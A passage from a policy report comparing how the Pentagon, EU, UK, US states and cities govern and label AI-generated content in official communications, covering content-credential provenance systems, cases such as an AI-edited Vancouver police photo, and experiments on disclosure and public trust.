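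The Instruction covers every part of the department, but only its public affairs work, such as news releases, photographs and social media posts. A matrix sets out when a product needs a notice, the Pentagon's word for a label. It sorts products by subject (national security and public safety, routine business, and routine business that follows a template) and by what the AI did. Staff must give notice if AI created content that is central to the final product, while the matrix only recommends notice if AI just edited the content, for example to improve its flow.

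The rules for when a communication needs a notice are the same for every subject, from a templated post about a base gym's opening hours to a statement about an air strike.

Even where notice is otherwise only recommended, staff must give it if people are likely to misunderstand or be concerned without it, or if the product appears as a named person's creative work. Suppose a Navy press officer writes a release about a minor collision in port and asks a chatbot to smooth the prose. Notice is normally optional, but it is required if the release carries the officer's byline. If the officer instead publishes a release that the chatbot drafted from five bullet points, notice is required with or without a byline. A request such as "make this clearer" is harder to classify, because the chatbot may add a sentence of its own and the Instruction has no test for when editing becomes creation.

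For text, the Pentagon's rule is stricter than EU law because it requires both a review and a notice. Under Article 50 of the EU AI Act, a ministry can leave off the label if it properly reviews an AI-drafted release and takes responsibility for it.

The drawback is that if most releases begin as AI drafts, most will carry a notice, and readers will have little reason to look at any of them. That could happen soon, since more than 1.6 million people in the department had used GenAI.mil, its official AI platform, by June 2026, according to the department's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO, 2026).

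The sample notice doesn't help much either. It says that the product "includes elements of AI-generated content" and that staff reviewed and edited these elements to verify that they were appropriate and complied with policy. "Elements" could mean one sentence or an entire photograph, and a picture can be appropriate and comply with policy without being accurate. The Instruction requires more than this, since any notice must state the purpose or extent of the AI use. A useful notice for the Navy release would be "AI drafted this text from an officer's notes, and the officer checked every figure". Staff must also be able to identify the AI-made parts of a product if someone asks, so reporters can ask the press office which parts those are.

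### The review plan and the metadata

Before a part of the department uses generative AI for public information, it must adopt an oversight plan that names the people who will review the output and explains how they will give notice. The Instruction suggests that reviewers check whether statements are attributed to the right person, whether they reflect sources generally considered authoritative, and whether newer sources have made them outdated.

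These checks are sensible, but the Instruction lists them only as criteria that a plan "may include". As the "Make America Healthy Again" report showed, they can also miss an invented paper credited to a real scientist, because such a paper can look authoritative.

Staff must repeat the notice's information in the file's metadata. The description field must give the purpose or extent of the AI use and state that someone reviewed the product. This field is the only natural place for that information in the National Archives' 2015 metadata guidance. The Instruction does not require staff to name the tool or save the prompt, so the description of an altered flood picture could read "AI used to adjust image" without showing whether an officer asked for deeper water. For an Army picture, the prompt would be on record because a separate Army rule requires staff to keep all prompts and outputs.

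Each part of the department must also document its use of generative AI and report on it when the Pentagon's public affairs chief asks. The reports cover good practice and any use that seems to pose a significant risk to public trust. The chief can then prohibit that use across the department.

### Pictures that would pass for photographs

The Instruction's strictest rules are for images. Staff must disclose any use of generative AI to create or edit a picture. They must label a photorealistic picture as a "photo illustration", an old press term for an image that uses photographic material but does not record a real scene. Such a picture may not misrepresent its subject, and its content and context must make it obvious that it is not a real photograph.

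Captions for authentic photographs must describe each change that goes beyond correction. Colour balancing, contrast adjustment and noise removal count as corrections because they help to record an event accurately. If staff darkened the sky and removed a parked car, the caption would have to mention both.

Another rule covers pictures that lose their labels when people crop, screenshot or repost them. Staff must rework any picture likely to be mistaken for a photograph until nobody would mistake it for one, even without its label or metadata. They may combine photographic and generated parts if the combination is obvious at a glance.

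The Pentagon's rules go well beyond Article 50, which only requires a clear label on a deep fake. The White House picture of Nekima Levy Armstrong would have broken them even with "AI-altered" printed across the bottom, because it misrepresented how she behaved and would pass for a photograph once someone cropped out the label.

The Instruction calls a picture photorealistic if it seems to show something real and people could mistake it for a photograph. Almost any picture that fits this definition is also likely to be confused with a photograph, so staff must rework it. The "photo illustration" label therefore ends up mainly on pictures that few people would mistake for photographs anyway. Staff would also have to rework some harmless images, such as a photorealistic AI image of a planned warship, although armed forces have published artists' impressions of unbuilt ships for decades. A designer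 who made the same image in ordinary 3D software would not have to answer the Instruction's questions about generative AI.

### A recruitment picture

Suppose an Army press office wants to encourage women to enlist. An officer plans to generate a picture for the office's social media accounts: a smiling female sergeant beside a helicopter at dawn. The Instruction has twelve questions for such a plan. (A paid recruiting advertisement might escape them if the Army treats marketing as separate from public affairs.)

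The department must have approved the AI tool for its networks. GenAI.mil should meet this requirement, and NGAUS's *Smarter Tools, Smarter Force* reports that it offers Google's Gemini, ChatGPT and xAI's models. The officer may not put unreleased material into a public tool, so uploading an unpublished photograph of a real sergeant to a commercial website would end the project. The office must also have tested the tool for public affairs work and have a plan to keep monitoring it. A good test would check uniforms, rank badges, flags and hands. Mediaite's *Trump Pentagon Roasted Over Comical Pete Hegseth AI Image With HUGE Problem* reports that an official Pentagon account posted an AI image of Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth with a finger missing and too few stars on the flag, apparently in the spring of 2025, before the Instruction existed.

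Next, the office needs its oversight plan, which has to show that AI would provide "timely and accurate information" more effectively than other means. The plan should fail here, because the Army has plenty of photographers and thousands of real female sergeants, and a picture of a woman who doesn't exist contains no accurate information about any of them. The officer could reply that generating a picture takes a minute and a photo shoot takes a day. A lenient supervisor might accept this, since the Instruction allows AI images when they are the most efficient means.

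The reviewer can easily see how the picture serves the office's communication goals, since it might reach more potential recruits, but then has to verify the output. The sergeant is invented and can't be verified, but the reviewer can check the uniform and the helicopter, and would need a source for any caption about record numbers of women joining.

The last four questions are about images. The officer is using generative AI to make one, so it needs a label and metadata. It is photorealistic and people would take it for a photograph, so the officer has to rework it. The officer could turn it into a painted poster labeled "illustration", or place a real photograph of a willing sergeant against an obviously drawn sky and label it "photo illustration". Either version still needs the notice if AI made a central part of it.

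The pro-Trump channel One America News used AI-generated pictures of women in uniform to illustrate an interview with the Pentagon's press secretary, Kingsley Wilson, about female recruitment. The pictures carried small watermarks from Grok, xAI's chatbot, and a Pentagon spokesperson told CNN that the department had not supplied them, according to The Daily Beast's *Trump’s Favorite TV Network Caught Using AI Deepfakes of Soldiers*. But the department's Rapid Response account shared the clip, according to Particle.news' *OAN and Gaetz Apologize for AI-Generated Soldier Images in Recruitment Segment*, which summarizes other outlets' reports.

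The Instruction only partly covers such a case. Staff who share other people's material on official accounts must keep any AI notice in the original, but this rule has no effect when a clip has no notice. They would still have to verify that the clip was fit for release, and anyone who looked closely would have seen the watermarks.

### The National Guard memo

The National Guard Bureau, the Pentagon body that works with the states' part-time military forces, issued its own memorandum on July 20, 2026. It allows military personnel, civilian employees and contractors who support the Bureau's public affairs office to use AI within the Pentagon's existing rules. They remain responsible for the accuracy, authenticity and appropriateness of whatever they release, according to Peck's *NGB Releases AI Guidance for Public Affairs*.

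The memo has less force in the states. Major Meg Wood of the Bureau told Peck that state press staff would receive it to consider for their own procedures. The Bureau also leaves AI training to the states. Guard units respond to floods and wildfires, often under a governor's command, so an altered disaster picture could do real damage at the state level, and neighbouring states could treat the same picture differently.

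Instruction 5400.19 has no known amendments. On August 28, 2026, the office that wrote it reissued its rules on training press staff as *Public Affairs and Visual Information Training and Education* (2026), under the department's new name, the Department of War. Instruction 5400.19 already requires the military's school for press officers to teach the AI rules.

### The ban in Brussels

The EU institutions chose a much simpler rule. The photographs and footage that the Commission offers journalists contain no AI-generated content. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier explained to Politico that authenticity was a priority in order to "foster citizens' trust", according to The Decoder's *EU bars AI-generated content from official communications, according to Politico*. Staff may still use AI to improve picture quality, but only under strict conditions, according to heise's *Authenticity offensive*.

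Under a ban, the press officer does not have to answer twelve questions, and a newspaper can use the Commission's pictures without wondering which are real. The labelling duty in Article 50 should also seldom arise for the institutions' own images.

The limits of the Commission's ban are harder to judge because the guidelines are internal. According to reports, they ban "fully" AI-generated pictures but allow the use of AI to improve quality. Adding tears to a genuine photograph fits neither category. Regnier's statement suggests that the Commission would not allow it, but a rule that applied only to fully generated images would not cover the kind of edit that misleads people most.

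The reported ban also doesn't cover text. The EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, states in its *Use of AI in Website Content Notification* that AI helps produce "certain content" on its website and that human editors review and approve everything. The notice doesn't identify which pages AI helped produce. That is probably lawful under Article 50, but readers can't tell whether the page they are reading is one of them.

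Until recently, EU institutions wrote little about their own use of AI. Pane (2026), in *When Institutions Speak through Machines*, analysed 85 EU policy documents from 1990 to 2025 and interviewed 30 officials, journalists and academics. The interviews were needed partly because the documents contained little or nothing about how AI was entering the institutions' communication.

Critics think the ban goes too far. Walter Pasquarelli, an adviser to the OECD, told Politico that "responsible use beats abstinence" and that the EU was missing a chance to show what transparent use looks like. Alexandru Voica, of the AI video company Synthesia, stressed the importance of responding quickly in a geopolitical crisis. Synthesia sells the tools that the ban excludes, and his argument is also weak because a spokesperson can record a statement on a phone in minutes, and viewers most need to know that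 the person on screen is real during a crisis.

Pasquarelli's argument is better. The EU requires everyone else to label deepfakes, and its own institutions could show how to do it well without putting synthetic pictures in their news material. German Chancellor Friedrich Merz, for instance, posted a deepfake of himself dancing to warn people about the technology. An exception for teaching, with a prominent label, would meet most of the criticism and leave the Commission's press photographs as trustworthy as before.

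### The British policy

Government Communications encourages its staff to use generative AI. Its suggested uses include first drafts, translations, infographics, narration in several accents, sign language by digital avatars, and campaign pictures adapted to different regions. In January 2026 the Cabinet Office minister Nick Thomas-Symonds named this policy as part of the guidance in force, according to Parallel Parliament's *Information Services* (2026).

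Staff may not create misleading content, or alter existing content in a way that removes or replaces its original meaning. The second rule directly covers the tears on Levy Armstrong's face, whether or not the image is labelled. It is arguably better drafted than the Pentagon's equivalent because it depends on whether the edit changes the meaning, not on how realistic the picture looks.

Staff also need written consent before they use AI to copy a real person's likeness for a government message. They must publish a record of this, for example in the video's description and in its alt text, the written description that screen readers use. If a minister agreed to have their voice cloned for an Arabic health message, the public should be able to find out that the voice was synthetic.

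The rule for other uses of generative AI is peculiar, because staff will consider and declare them "when doing so supports the key messages of a campaign". If a housing campaign showed a photorealistic AI image of a finished estate in Leeds, a label might make the programme look less impressive. The label would then not support the campaign's message, so the policy would not require one. But residents who thought the estate was real would be misled, which the policy forbids, and staff would have to notice that conflict themselves. The Pentagon's test of whether people are likely to misunderstand is much better because it depends on the audience's interests rather than the campaign's.

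The policy sets different review rules for fixed and interactive products. For a press release or poster, the communicator who makes it and the person leading the activity both take part in oversight. For a chatbot, the team oversees design, configuration and testing before launch. The policy doesn't require anyone to check individual answers, which would be impossible at scale, so the testing has to be good. Advertising agencies and other contractors must follow the policy too. This partly closes the gap in EU law that lets a ministry avoid the labelling duty when a hired agency decides how to use AI.

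The current version of Government Communications' *Generative AI policy* is dated August 1, 2025. In December 2025, it cited the Government Publicity Conventions as a source of its values. By July 2026, it cited the Guiding Principles of Government Communications instead, with the date and list of updates unchanged. The edit is small, but Government Communications promises in the policy to publish a log of changes.

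### Canada, American states and cities

Canada's federal guide on generative AI tells institutions to identify content they produced with it and to let people know when they are dealing with an AI tool. Unlike the British rule, this guidance applies whether or not a label helps the campaign.

California has gone further by putting its requirements into law. Under its Generative Artificial Intelligence Accountability Act of 2024, a state agency that uses generative AI to communicate directly with a person about government services or benefits must include a disclaimer and explain how to reach a human employee. The Act would require a disclaimer on an AI-written letter about unemployment benefits, but not a label on an AI-generated picture that the same agency posts on X. By contrast, the EU's rule on text covers published text but not letters to individuals.

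Some cities have written their own rules. Seattle adopted a policy in 2023 that requires staff to attribute every AI-generated image or video to the system that made it. Boston's guidelines from the same year ask staff to check AI-written text and disclose the model they used.

Other governments have detailed rules for official accounts that were not written with AI in mind. Georgia's standard for state agencies, the Georgia Technology Authority's *Social Media Responsible Use* (2025), does not mention AI, but two of its general rules would still matter. Agencies must archive every post before deleting it, so a record of a fake post would remain after its removal. They also need written permission to share a person's photograph, unless they took it in a public place. If an agency altered its own photograph of an arrest on a public street, this rule would not help the person arrested.

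### The White House, Homeland Security and OMB

The federal government once planned a common standard. President Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI directed the Commerce Department to develop guidance on labelling AI-generated content and authenticating official content (ExecutiveGov, 2023). Section 4.5 of the order also directed OMB to tell agencies how to label and authenticate what they publish (Federal Register, *Executive Order 14110*, 2023). President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and no such guidance from OMB is known.

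The memorandum now in force is OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, sent to the heads of departments and agencies on April 3, 2025. According to the Federation of American Scientists, it replaced a Biden-era memorandum and gives each agency more discretion. Agencies must publish an inventory of their AI uses at least once a year and apply minimum safeguards to "high-impact" AI, according to Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies*. High-impact AI is, roughly, AI whose output is a main basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety, so a synthetic picture on an agency's X account will rarely qualify.

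Agencies also had 270 days, until late December 2025, to write their own policies on generative AI, Gourley reported in *White House Orders Federal Agencies to Accelerate AI Adoption*. Each agency could decide how far its policy covered public images. There is no known published rule from OMB, Homeland Security or the White House on labelling synthetic media in official posts.

Homeland Security's January 2026 inventory of AI tools lists Google's Veo 3 video generator and Adobe Firefly for editing public affairs material, with an estimated 100 to 1,000 licences, according to Government Technology's *DHS Using Google and Adobe AI to Make Videos*. But outsiders still can't tell which of the department's videos came from these tools, or whether a given video is AI-made at all. The Pentagon, by contrast, has to label individual products, but GAO notes that it is exempt from certain inventory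 reporting requirements. The public would need both kinds of disclosure to check either department properly.

The lack of a White House rule affects departments that have their own rules. Ramesh Srinivasan, a professor at UCLA, told Huamani that official AI posts give other people in positions of power permission to share unlabelled synthetic content. If a Pentagon press officer cites the Instruction when asking a superior to rework a realistic picture, the superior can cite the White House account as a precedent.

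### Whether anyone complies

Nobody appears to have audited compliance with any of these policies, so the evidence is anecdotal. The Pentagon's vocabulary is in use, for example in The Focus (2025), a National Guard magazine that in December 2025 credited an image of Guard members as a "U.S. Army photo illustration". Readers can't tell from the credit whether AI was involved, because designers used that term for composites long before image generators existed. That is a good reason for the Instruction to require a separate mention of AI.

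Labels can also fail after staff have done everything right. Particle.news' *DHS Confirms AI Video Use* reports that platforms including X and DVIDS, the Pentagon's site for distributing photographs and video, have removed AI labels or failed to display them. If so, the department's requirement that pictures make sense without their labels addresses a real problem.

Officials not covered by the department's rules often just delete the picture. In April 2026, after American forces rescued a colonel in Iran, Texas Governor Greg Abbott shared an AI-generated image supposedly showing the rescue and then deleted it, according to PolitiFact. Deletion stops the account from spreading the image, but people who have already seen it aren't told it was fake.

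### What happens when staff break the policy

Instruction 5400.19 sets no penalty for violations. Military law punishes service members who disobey a general regulation or neglect their duties, but military courts don't usually convict people for departing from guidance, and parts of the Instruction are phrased as guidance. A civilian press officer could face ordinary workplace discipline. A superior would probably have a picture that broke the rules taken down, and the public affairs chief could prohibit that use of AI.

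The Instruction depends on superiors who want it to work, so it is least useful when a superior ordered the misleading picture. Enforcement then falls to the department's inspector general or to Congress. The Secretary can also change the rule at any time.

In Britain, the Civil Service Code is part of civil servants' terms of employment, so an official who knowingly published a misleading picture could face discipline even though the AI policy has no penalties of its own. A member of the public could complain about an EU institution's conduct to the European Ombudsman, whose recommendations are not binding, but the complaint would be hard to write without access to the institution's internal guidelines.

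American courts rarely let outsiders sue to enforce an agency's internal instructions, but a violation can still serve as evidence. When Judge John Tunheim dismissed the case against Nasra Ahmed, one point against the government was that its posts had probably violated the Justice Department's own policy. A written rule could also help a Privacy Act plaintiff show that the agency acted willfully, because a Pentagon press officer who had read the Instruction would have difficulty claiming that altering a face was a mistake.

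## Proving that a message is official and unaltered

An agency's AI policy binds its own staff, but it doesn't help someone who finds a government notice in a neighbour's Facebook post tell whether the government issued it or whether anyone has changed it since. The labels and machine-readable markings that EU law requires show only whether someone used AI. People often confuse them with provenance, the verifiable history of a file (who made it, with what, and what they changed), and with authentication, which shows that a message comes from the body named on it.

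A file can pass one of these tests and fail another. The White House's picture of Nekima Levy Armstrong passes authentication because it came from the official account, but it had no label, and Google's detector gave inconsistent results. A vaccine poster could have both a label and a watermark and still be fake, because anyone can generate a poster and paste in a ministry's logo. Two signals in one file can also contradict each other. According to *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026), a signed record naming a human author can be cryptographically valid even if an AI model produced the pixels and they carry the model's watermark. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) treats such a conflict as useful because it gives a reviewer a reason to investigate.

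### How content credentials work

The best-known provenance system is content credentials, which are cryptographically signed metadata attached to a file. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), formed in 2021 to merge projects led by Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC, writes the technical standard, which governments can use for free.

Suppose a county photographer takes a picture of a flooded road, and the county wants to publish it with credentials.

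1. The camera records facts about the picture, such as the device, the time and the place. Leica sold the first consumer camera that could do this in October 2023. If an AI tool had made the picture, the tool could record that instead.
2. The camera puts these facts in a "manifest", together with a code calculated from the picture, which would come out differently if someone changed the picture. It then signs the manifest with a secret key. A certificate from an outside authority links the key to a known product or organisation.
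3. A press officer crops and brightens the picture. The editing software adds a second signed manifest that lists these changes, and keeps the first.
4. The county signs the finished picture as its publisher. This signature is what authenticates the picture as official.
5. A reader opens the picture in a checking tool, which recalculates the code, tests the signatures and compares the certificates with a list of trusted ones. If someone has changed a protected part of the file, the check fails.

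The county could sign the file only at publication. *Content Credentials* (January 2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency and the cyber security agencies of Australia, Canada and Britain, lets organisations add credentials at capture, during editing or just before publication. Signing this late doesn't require new cameras, but the file's recorded history then starts on that day. If someone had made the water look deeper the evening before, the credentials wouldn't show it.

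The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Public content provenance for organizations*, written with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compares provenance services to a notary, who confirms a signer's identity, witnesses the signature and keeps a register. It warns that organisations which "self-sign" their own records are unlikely to gain trust. That is right about a file's history, because a county vouching for its own edits has a conflict of interest. It applies much less to authentication, because a reader checking whether a notice came from the county needs only the county's signature.

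Credentials work better for images than for text. In *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026), a Microsoft study, Young, Vaughan and colleagues note that the credentials standard covers text only in files that can hold metadata, such as PDFs and Office documents. A press release pasted into a post on X can't carry credentials.

### Screenshots and stripped metadata

Screenshots lose credentials, like other metadata, and most ways of uploading a picture to a platform also strip them out, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). Readers therefore can't conclude anything from missing credentials, because a genuine picture that has passed through a messaging app looks the same as one that never had any.

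"Durable" credentials are meant to fix this. The publisher puts an identifying number in the picture itself, as an invisible watermark, and keeps the signed manifest in a database. If a resident forwards a screenshot of the flooded road, a checking tool can read the number and fetch the manifest. The database can also hold a fingerprint, a code calculated from how the picture looks, so the tool can search for a match if the watermark is gone too. The NSA's guidance mentions experiments that recovered credentials even from printed copies.

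Young and colleagues think a watermark that links to a securely signed manifest is reliable enough to show to the public. They would leave fingerprints to forensic investigators, because a fingerprint match can't give high confidence. With either method, the county has to keep the database running for as long as it wants people to be able to check its messages. Readers also need a tool that recognises the county's watermark. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security doesn't count watermarks as provenance and notes that few parties can read the invisible kind.

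### What a valid signature does not prove

A valid signature shows that the holder of a key signed certain claims and that the protected part of the file hasn't changed since. It doesn't show that the claims are true or that the edit log is complete. *Signing Right Away* (2025) explains that if someone feeds a fake video stream into a device, the signing software will sign it like any other. A photographer could get a similar result by pointing a signing camera at a fake image on a good screen.

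If the White House had signed its altered picture of Levy Armstrong, the signature would have been valid. An edit log might have shown that someone used an AI tool on the original photograph. But if an official had added the tears in software that keeps no log and signed the picture only at publication, its credentials would not have revealed the change.

Officials can overstate what content credentials prove. Arizona's secretary of state, Adrian Fontes, whose office oversees elections, began a trial of them in January 2025. In *Fontes Promotes a Transparent Digital Environment on Opening Day* (2025), his office told voters that when they see its media with valid credentials, "they can be assured that the content they are consuming is authentic". That is a fair claim about where a picture came from, but many voters will take it as a claim about what the picture shows.

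Even the narrower guarantee is weaker than it looks. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) tested the standard and the tools that implement it, and concluded that neither meets its own security goals. Most of them work at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, but one is from the NSA, which had recommended credentials 15 months earlier. Several of their findings apply directly to official media.

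- The team replaced the trusted timestamp on a signed image, and checking tools displayed the new date without a warning. A forger might use this to pass off an old flood picture as a recent one.
- They changed the location recorded in a photograph from Google's Pixel 10 Pro phone. The signature stayed valid because the phone stores the location outside the protected part of the file.
- Checking tools don't have to test whether a certificate has been cancelled. After a photographer got a Nikon camera to sign an AI image, Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. Months later, one approved tool called the signature valid and another called it invalid, and neither mentioned the revocation.
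- An image from Arizona's trial passed the check in January 2025 and failed it a year later, although nobody had changed the file.

The Nikon case should worry governments most because someone who steals an agency's key could sign fake evacuation orders in its name, and some tools would still accept them after the agency had cancelled the certificate. The Arizona failure is less alarming but awkward for an election office, since federal law requires it to keep election records for 22 months.

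Golaszewski and colleagues advise against relying on the standard yet for journalism, legal evidence or financial disclosures. The underlying cryptography is sound and the faults lie in how the standard uses it, so they look fixable. The coalition adopted some of the team's suggestions in January 2026 but none in its next version, in April. Until it adopts more of them, an agency that signs its pictures should also keep the originals on its own website, where readers can check copies against them.

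### The Vancouver drug photograph

On June 24, 2026, the Vancouver Police Department posted a picture of seized drugs and cash, with a statement that officers had made nine arrests around a busy transit station in 24 hours. Police said they had seized 114 grams of drugs, $3,000, several knives and a samurai sword. The picture was labeled "Made with AI" on X. On Facebook it had no such label, but readers noticed its poor quality, and some of the $50 bills seemed to be marked "20". One commenter asked whether police were now faking evidence.

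Vancouver police Sergeant Adam Donalson told CTV News that staff had "used software to edit out the names of the accused" (Steacy, 2026, *Vancouver police explain 'made with AI' image of seized drugs, cash*). The department deleted the picture and posted the original, cropped to remove the names. It didn't answer when CTV asked whether it had a policy on AI in public communications.

The police had a good reason to remove the names, since showing them beside a pile of drugs could harm people awaiting trial. But the banknotes suggest that the software redrew much more than the names, probably without anyone noticing. The "Made with AI" label was accurate but misled people because it didn't distinguish a picture of invented drugs from a picture of real drugs with some text removed.

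A signed edit history could have settled part of this by showing that a camera took the original photograph, when it did so, and that someone later edited it with an AI tool. If the tool had also recorded which areas it changed, viewers could have seen whether the changes went beyond the names. Young and colleagues recommend that verification sites display this information, along with small copies of the earlier versions. In Vancouver, however, a legible copy of the original would have published the names the police were trying to hide.

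An edit history could not have shown that the packets contained drugs, that they came from those nine arrests, or that officers hadn't arranged the table for the camera. Those questions depend on lab tests and evidence logs. If Facebook had stripped the metadata, the edit history would not have helped viewers there.

Covering each name with a black bar would have been much simpler. It would have hidden the names, left the banknotes unchanged and shown every viewer, on any platform, that someone had covered something.

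Young and colleagues worry about people creating this confusion on purpose through what they call "reversal" attacks, which make authentic content look synthetic or synthetic content look authentic. Someone who wanted to discredit a genuine photograph of police violence could make a trivial AI edit to it, post the result and rely on the AI label to make people doubt the photograph. The Vancouver police accidentally did roughly the same thing to their own evidence.

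### The fake Mississippi advisory

Impersonators try to make their own messages look official. SuperTalk Mississippi's *Mississippi DPS warns of AI-generated fake public safety advisory* (2026) reported that on December 2, 2026, the Mississippi Department of Public Safety was warning residents about an AI-generated post containing a fake safety advisory in Governor Tate Reeves's name. The advisory announced statewide restrictions on trail rides, horseback gatherings, bonfires and other large outdoor events from January 1, 2027. It had state seals, agency identifiers, a fabricated signature and a QR code, according to Bureau of AI's *Fake AI-generated advisory impersonating Mississippi Gov. Tate Reeves spread on social media*, an entry in a register of AI incidents. The entry draws on the local television station WAPT. Nobody has reported who made the advisory or with which tool.

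A seal or handwritten signature does not prove that a letter is official, because anyone can copy it from a real one. A cryptographic signature depends on the document's content, so it becomes invalid if copied to another document.

The QR code was the most dangerous part of the fake notice. People now expect a code on an official notice to lead to confirmation, but a forger can link it to a page that confirms the forgery or asks for personal details. The department told people not to scan the code or share the document, and to verify announcements through official state channels. That means finding those channels independently of the document, for instance by typing in the address of the governor's or the department's website. Only U.S. government bodies can register addresses ending in .gov, which makes official sites easier to recognize. A resident could also have phoned the department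 or questioned why an "advisory" was imposing bans.

Content credentials would have helped only a little. The forgery carried none, and readers would have found that suspicious only if Mississippi signed all its notices and residents knew it. The NSA's guidance argues for consistent signing because unsigned fakes are then harder to pass off as the signer's own. For a written notice, though, a public web page listing every order and advisory in force would serve the same purpose at lower cost. Residents can check it without special software, even if the notice has been screenshotted many times. The page is weakest in the first minutes of an emergency, when a real warning may reach phones before anyone has updated it.

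### Which governments sign their media

Very few governments are known to sign what they publish. In its trial, Arizona used tools from Microsoft and the verification company Truepic on photographs from the opening day of the state legislature, and the office put them on a page of certified media. Fontes compared credentials to a "blue checkmark for photos and videos" and planned to urge other leaders to adopt them. The Pentagon advises its press staff to add credentials, but there is no known count of how many do.

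Britain has helped write two sets of guidance on provenance but has not announced a signing programme of its own. In May 2026 a member of Parliament asked what the Government Communication Service was doing to add cryptographic authentication and watermarks to official media. The Cabinet Office minister Nick Thomas-Symonds replied on June 9 that the service works with media partners and uses AI tools, verification systems and "third-party brand safety tools" (Parallel Parliament, *Disinformation*, 2026). Brand safety tools keep advertisements off unsuitable websites, but they do not help people recognise a fake message. Thomas-Symonds mentioned no plan to sign or watermark anything, so there probably isn't one.

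In its guidance, the NSA tells organisations to prepare by preserving metadata through every internal step and storing their media securely, preferably in read-only form. Both measures help even an agency that never digitally signs its pictures, because it can then produce the original when someone disputes a copy.

### Costs and objections

Signing costs money even though the specifications are free. An agency has to change how its staff edit and publish, protect its keys, maintain a database if it wants durable credentials, and perhaps buy new cameras. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security warns that systems bought now may soon be obsolete, and suggests starting with critical content or signing only at publication. That seems sensible for a county, where a fake evacuation order could do much more harm than a fake photograph of a ribbon-cutting. No government appears to have published its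 signing costs.

Readers also have to notice that a picture has credentials, open a tool and interpret the result, which Infosecurity Magazine's *Cyber Agencies Push for Digital Trust Amid AI Era* calls "an unfair burden on the end user". Few people will do this for a picture they scroll past, but journalists and fact-checkers will, so official signatures may help the public mostly through their reporting.

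Checking can also expose the person who checks. *Privacy and security challenges of content provenance and authenticity systems* (McCollum, 2026) compares the security research on C2PA with work on its human rights risks. Websites that verify uploaded files receive the whole file, its metadata, the user's internet address and the time of the check. Some tools that run on the user's own device contact a server every minute while in use. If a government ran the checking site for its own pictures, it could learn which reporters doubted them, and when. Photographers face a related risk, because the metadata in signed pictures can link the pictures to a single device even if each has its own certificate. This may be an unacceptable risk for a protester filming the police, though a press office can accept it.

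The NSA's guidance says that a picture shouldn't be trusted less because it lacks provenance data, but acknowledges that people may come to suspect anything without it. This suspicion would fall more heavily on citizens, most of whom don't have the cameras and certificates that governments can afford. It would also add to the liar's dividend, the benefit people gain by dismissing real evidence as fake. For example, the White House could have signed its false picture of Levy Armstrong, while her husband's genuine video might well have had no signature.

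## Effects on public trust

Critics often say that official fakes erode trust in government. After the White House altered the arrest photograph of Nekima Levy Armstrong, Michael Spikes, who studies media literacy at Northwestern University, told Huamani that sharing such content "is eroding the trust" people should have in the federal government to give them accurate information. Spikes may well be right, but he was giving his expert judgment rather than reporting a measurement. Most of the relevant experiments used news, advertisements or social media posts that did not come from a government.

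Public trust can be divided into three kinds. Trust in a message is the belief that a particular post is accurate. Trust in an agency is the belief that the body behind the post is honest and competent, so it carries over to the next post. Trust in official information generally is a willingness to believe what any public body publishes. One kind can fall without the others. For example, a resident might doubt a county's AI-illustrated recycling leaflet and still obey the county's evacuation order.

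Some survey questions fall between these categories. *Enhancing Citizen-Government Communication with AI* (2025), a study of officials' replies to citizens in China, asked participants how much a single reply had added to their trust in government. This measures the effect of one exchange, not overall trust in government.

### Health posts with and without disclosure

The closest test of the critics' claim used real government messages. In *The Disclosure Dilemma*, Long, Oyewole and colleagues showed 1,500 American adults four Instagram posts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), about antibiotics, strep throat, melanoma and hearing loss. As far as the researchers knew, AI had made none of the posts. They randomly assigned participants to five groups and varied only what they told each group about AI.

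One group saw no mention of AI, and another saw a statement that the CDC had not used it. Two groups saw a badge on each post saying that AI had either "edited" or "generated" it. The last group saw the posts without a badge and then read that, according to news reports, the CDC had been making such posts with AI and had decided not to disclose it.

The badges lowered the credibility of the messages by 0.18 points on a seven-point scale, from about 6.2. They barely affected how trustworthy people thought the CDC was (a fall of 0.01 points). Among people who learned about the AI only afterwards, ratings of the CDC's trustworthiness fell by 0.51 points, from about 5.6. That is roughly a third of a standard deviation, which researchers would normally call a small to medium effect.

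People who saw a badge also learned less from the posts. Long and colleagues describe this as knowing 17% less, which overstates the effect because 17% is the drop in the odds of a correct answer. Participants got about 79% of the questions right, so the drop lowers the share of correct answers by about three percentage points, or a quarter of a question on an eight-question quiz.

The last group learned both that the CDC had used AI and that it had hidden this. But people who saw a badge also believed that the CDC had used AI, and their trust in the agency held up. The concealment therefore probably caused most of the loss of trust. The experiment is limited because participants answered straight after reading one sentence about news reports, and every post was accurate. It didn't test what happens when an agency hides that a picture was made with AI and the picture is also false, though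 that seems unlikely to do less harm.

People who saw no mention of AI didn't suspect it, so hiding its use doesn't reduce trust in an agency until somebody finds out. But the risk of exposure grows with each post. If an agency publishes 100 undisclosed AI posts, each with an independent 1% chance of exposure, there is about a 63% chance that at least one will be discovered.

Other experiments on government use of AI measure different things.

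- *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) measured trust in government after people read about AI handling routine tasks. When the description stressed tangible benefits, trust was higher than for purely human management (a regression coefficient of 0.36). This concerns administration, not communication.
- Nikolova, Milanova and Wang (2026), in *When AI Does the Work*, credited identical public health slogans to AI or to a human, with 1,511 Americans and 2,117 Dutch people. They measured how meaningful participants found the task and how much effort they would put in, not trust.
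- *When GenAI writes public foresight reports* (2025) tested, with 307 people, how authorship affects whether government reports convince readers and whether people want to read them.
- Biddle, Chernykh and Sanhueza Petrarca (2025), in *AI-Generated Political Information and Democracy*, registered an experiment with about 3,500 Australians on AI, trust in investigating authorities and confidence in elections. They finished collecting answers in December 2025. Their results could help, but the registration contains only the design.

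### The cost of disclosing AI use

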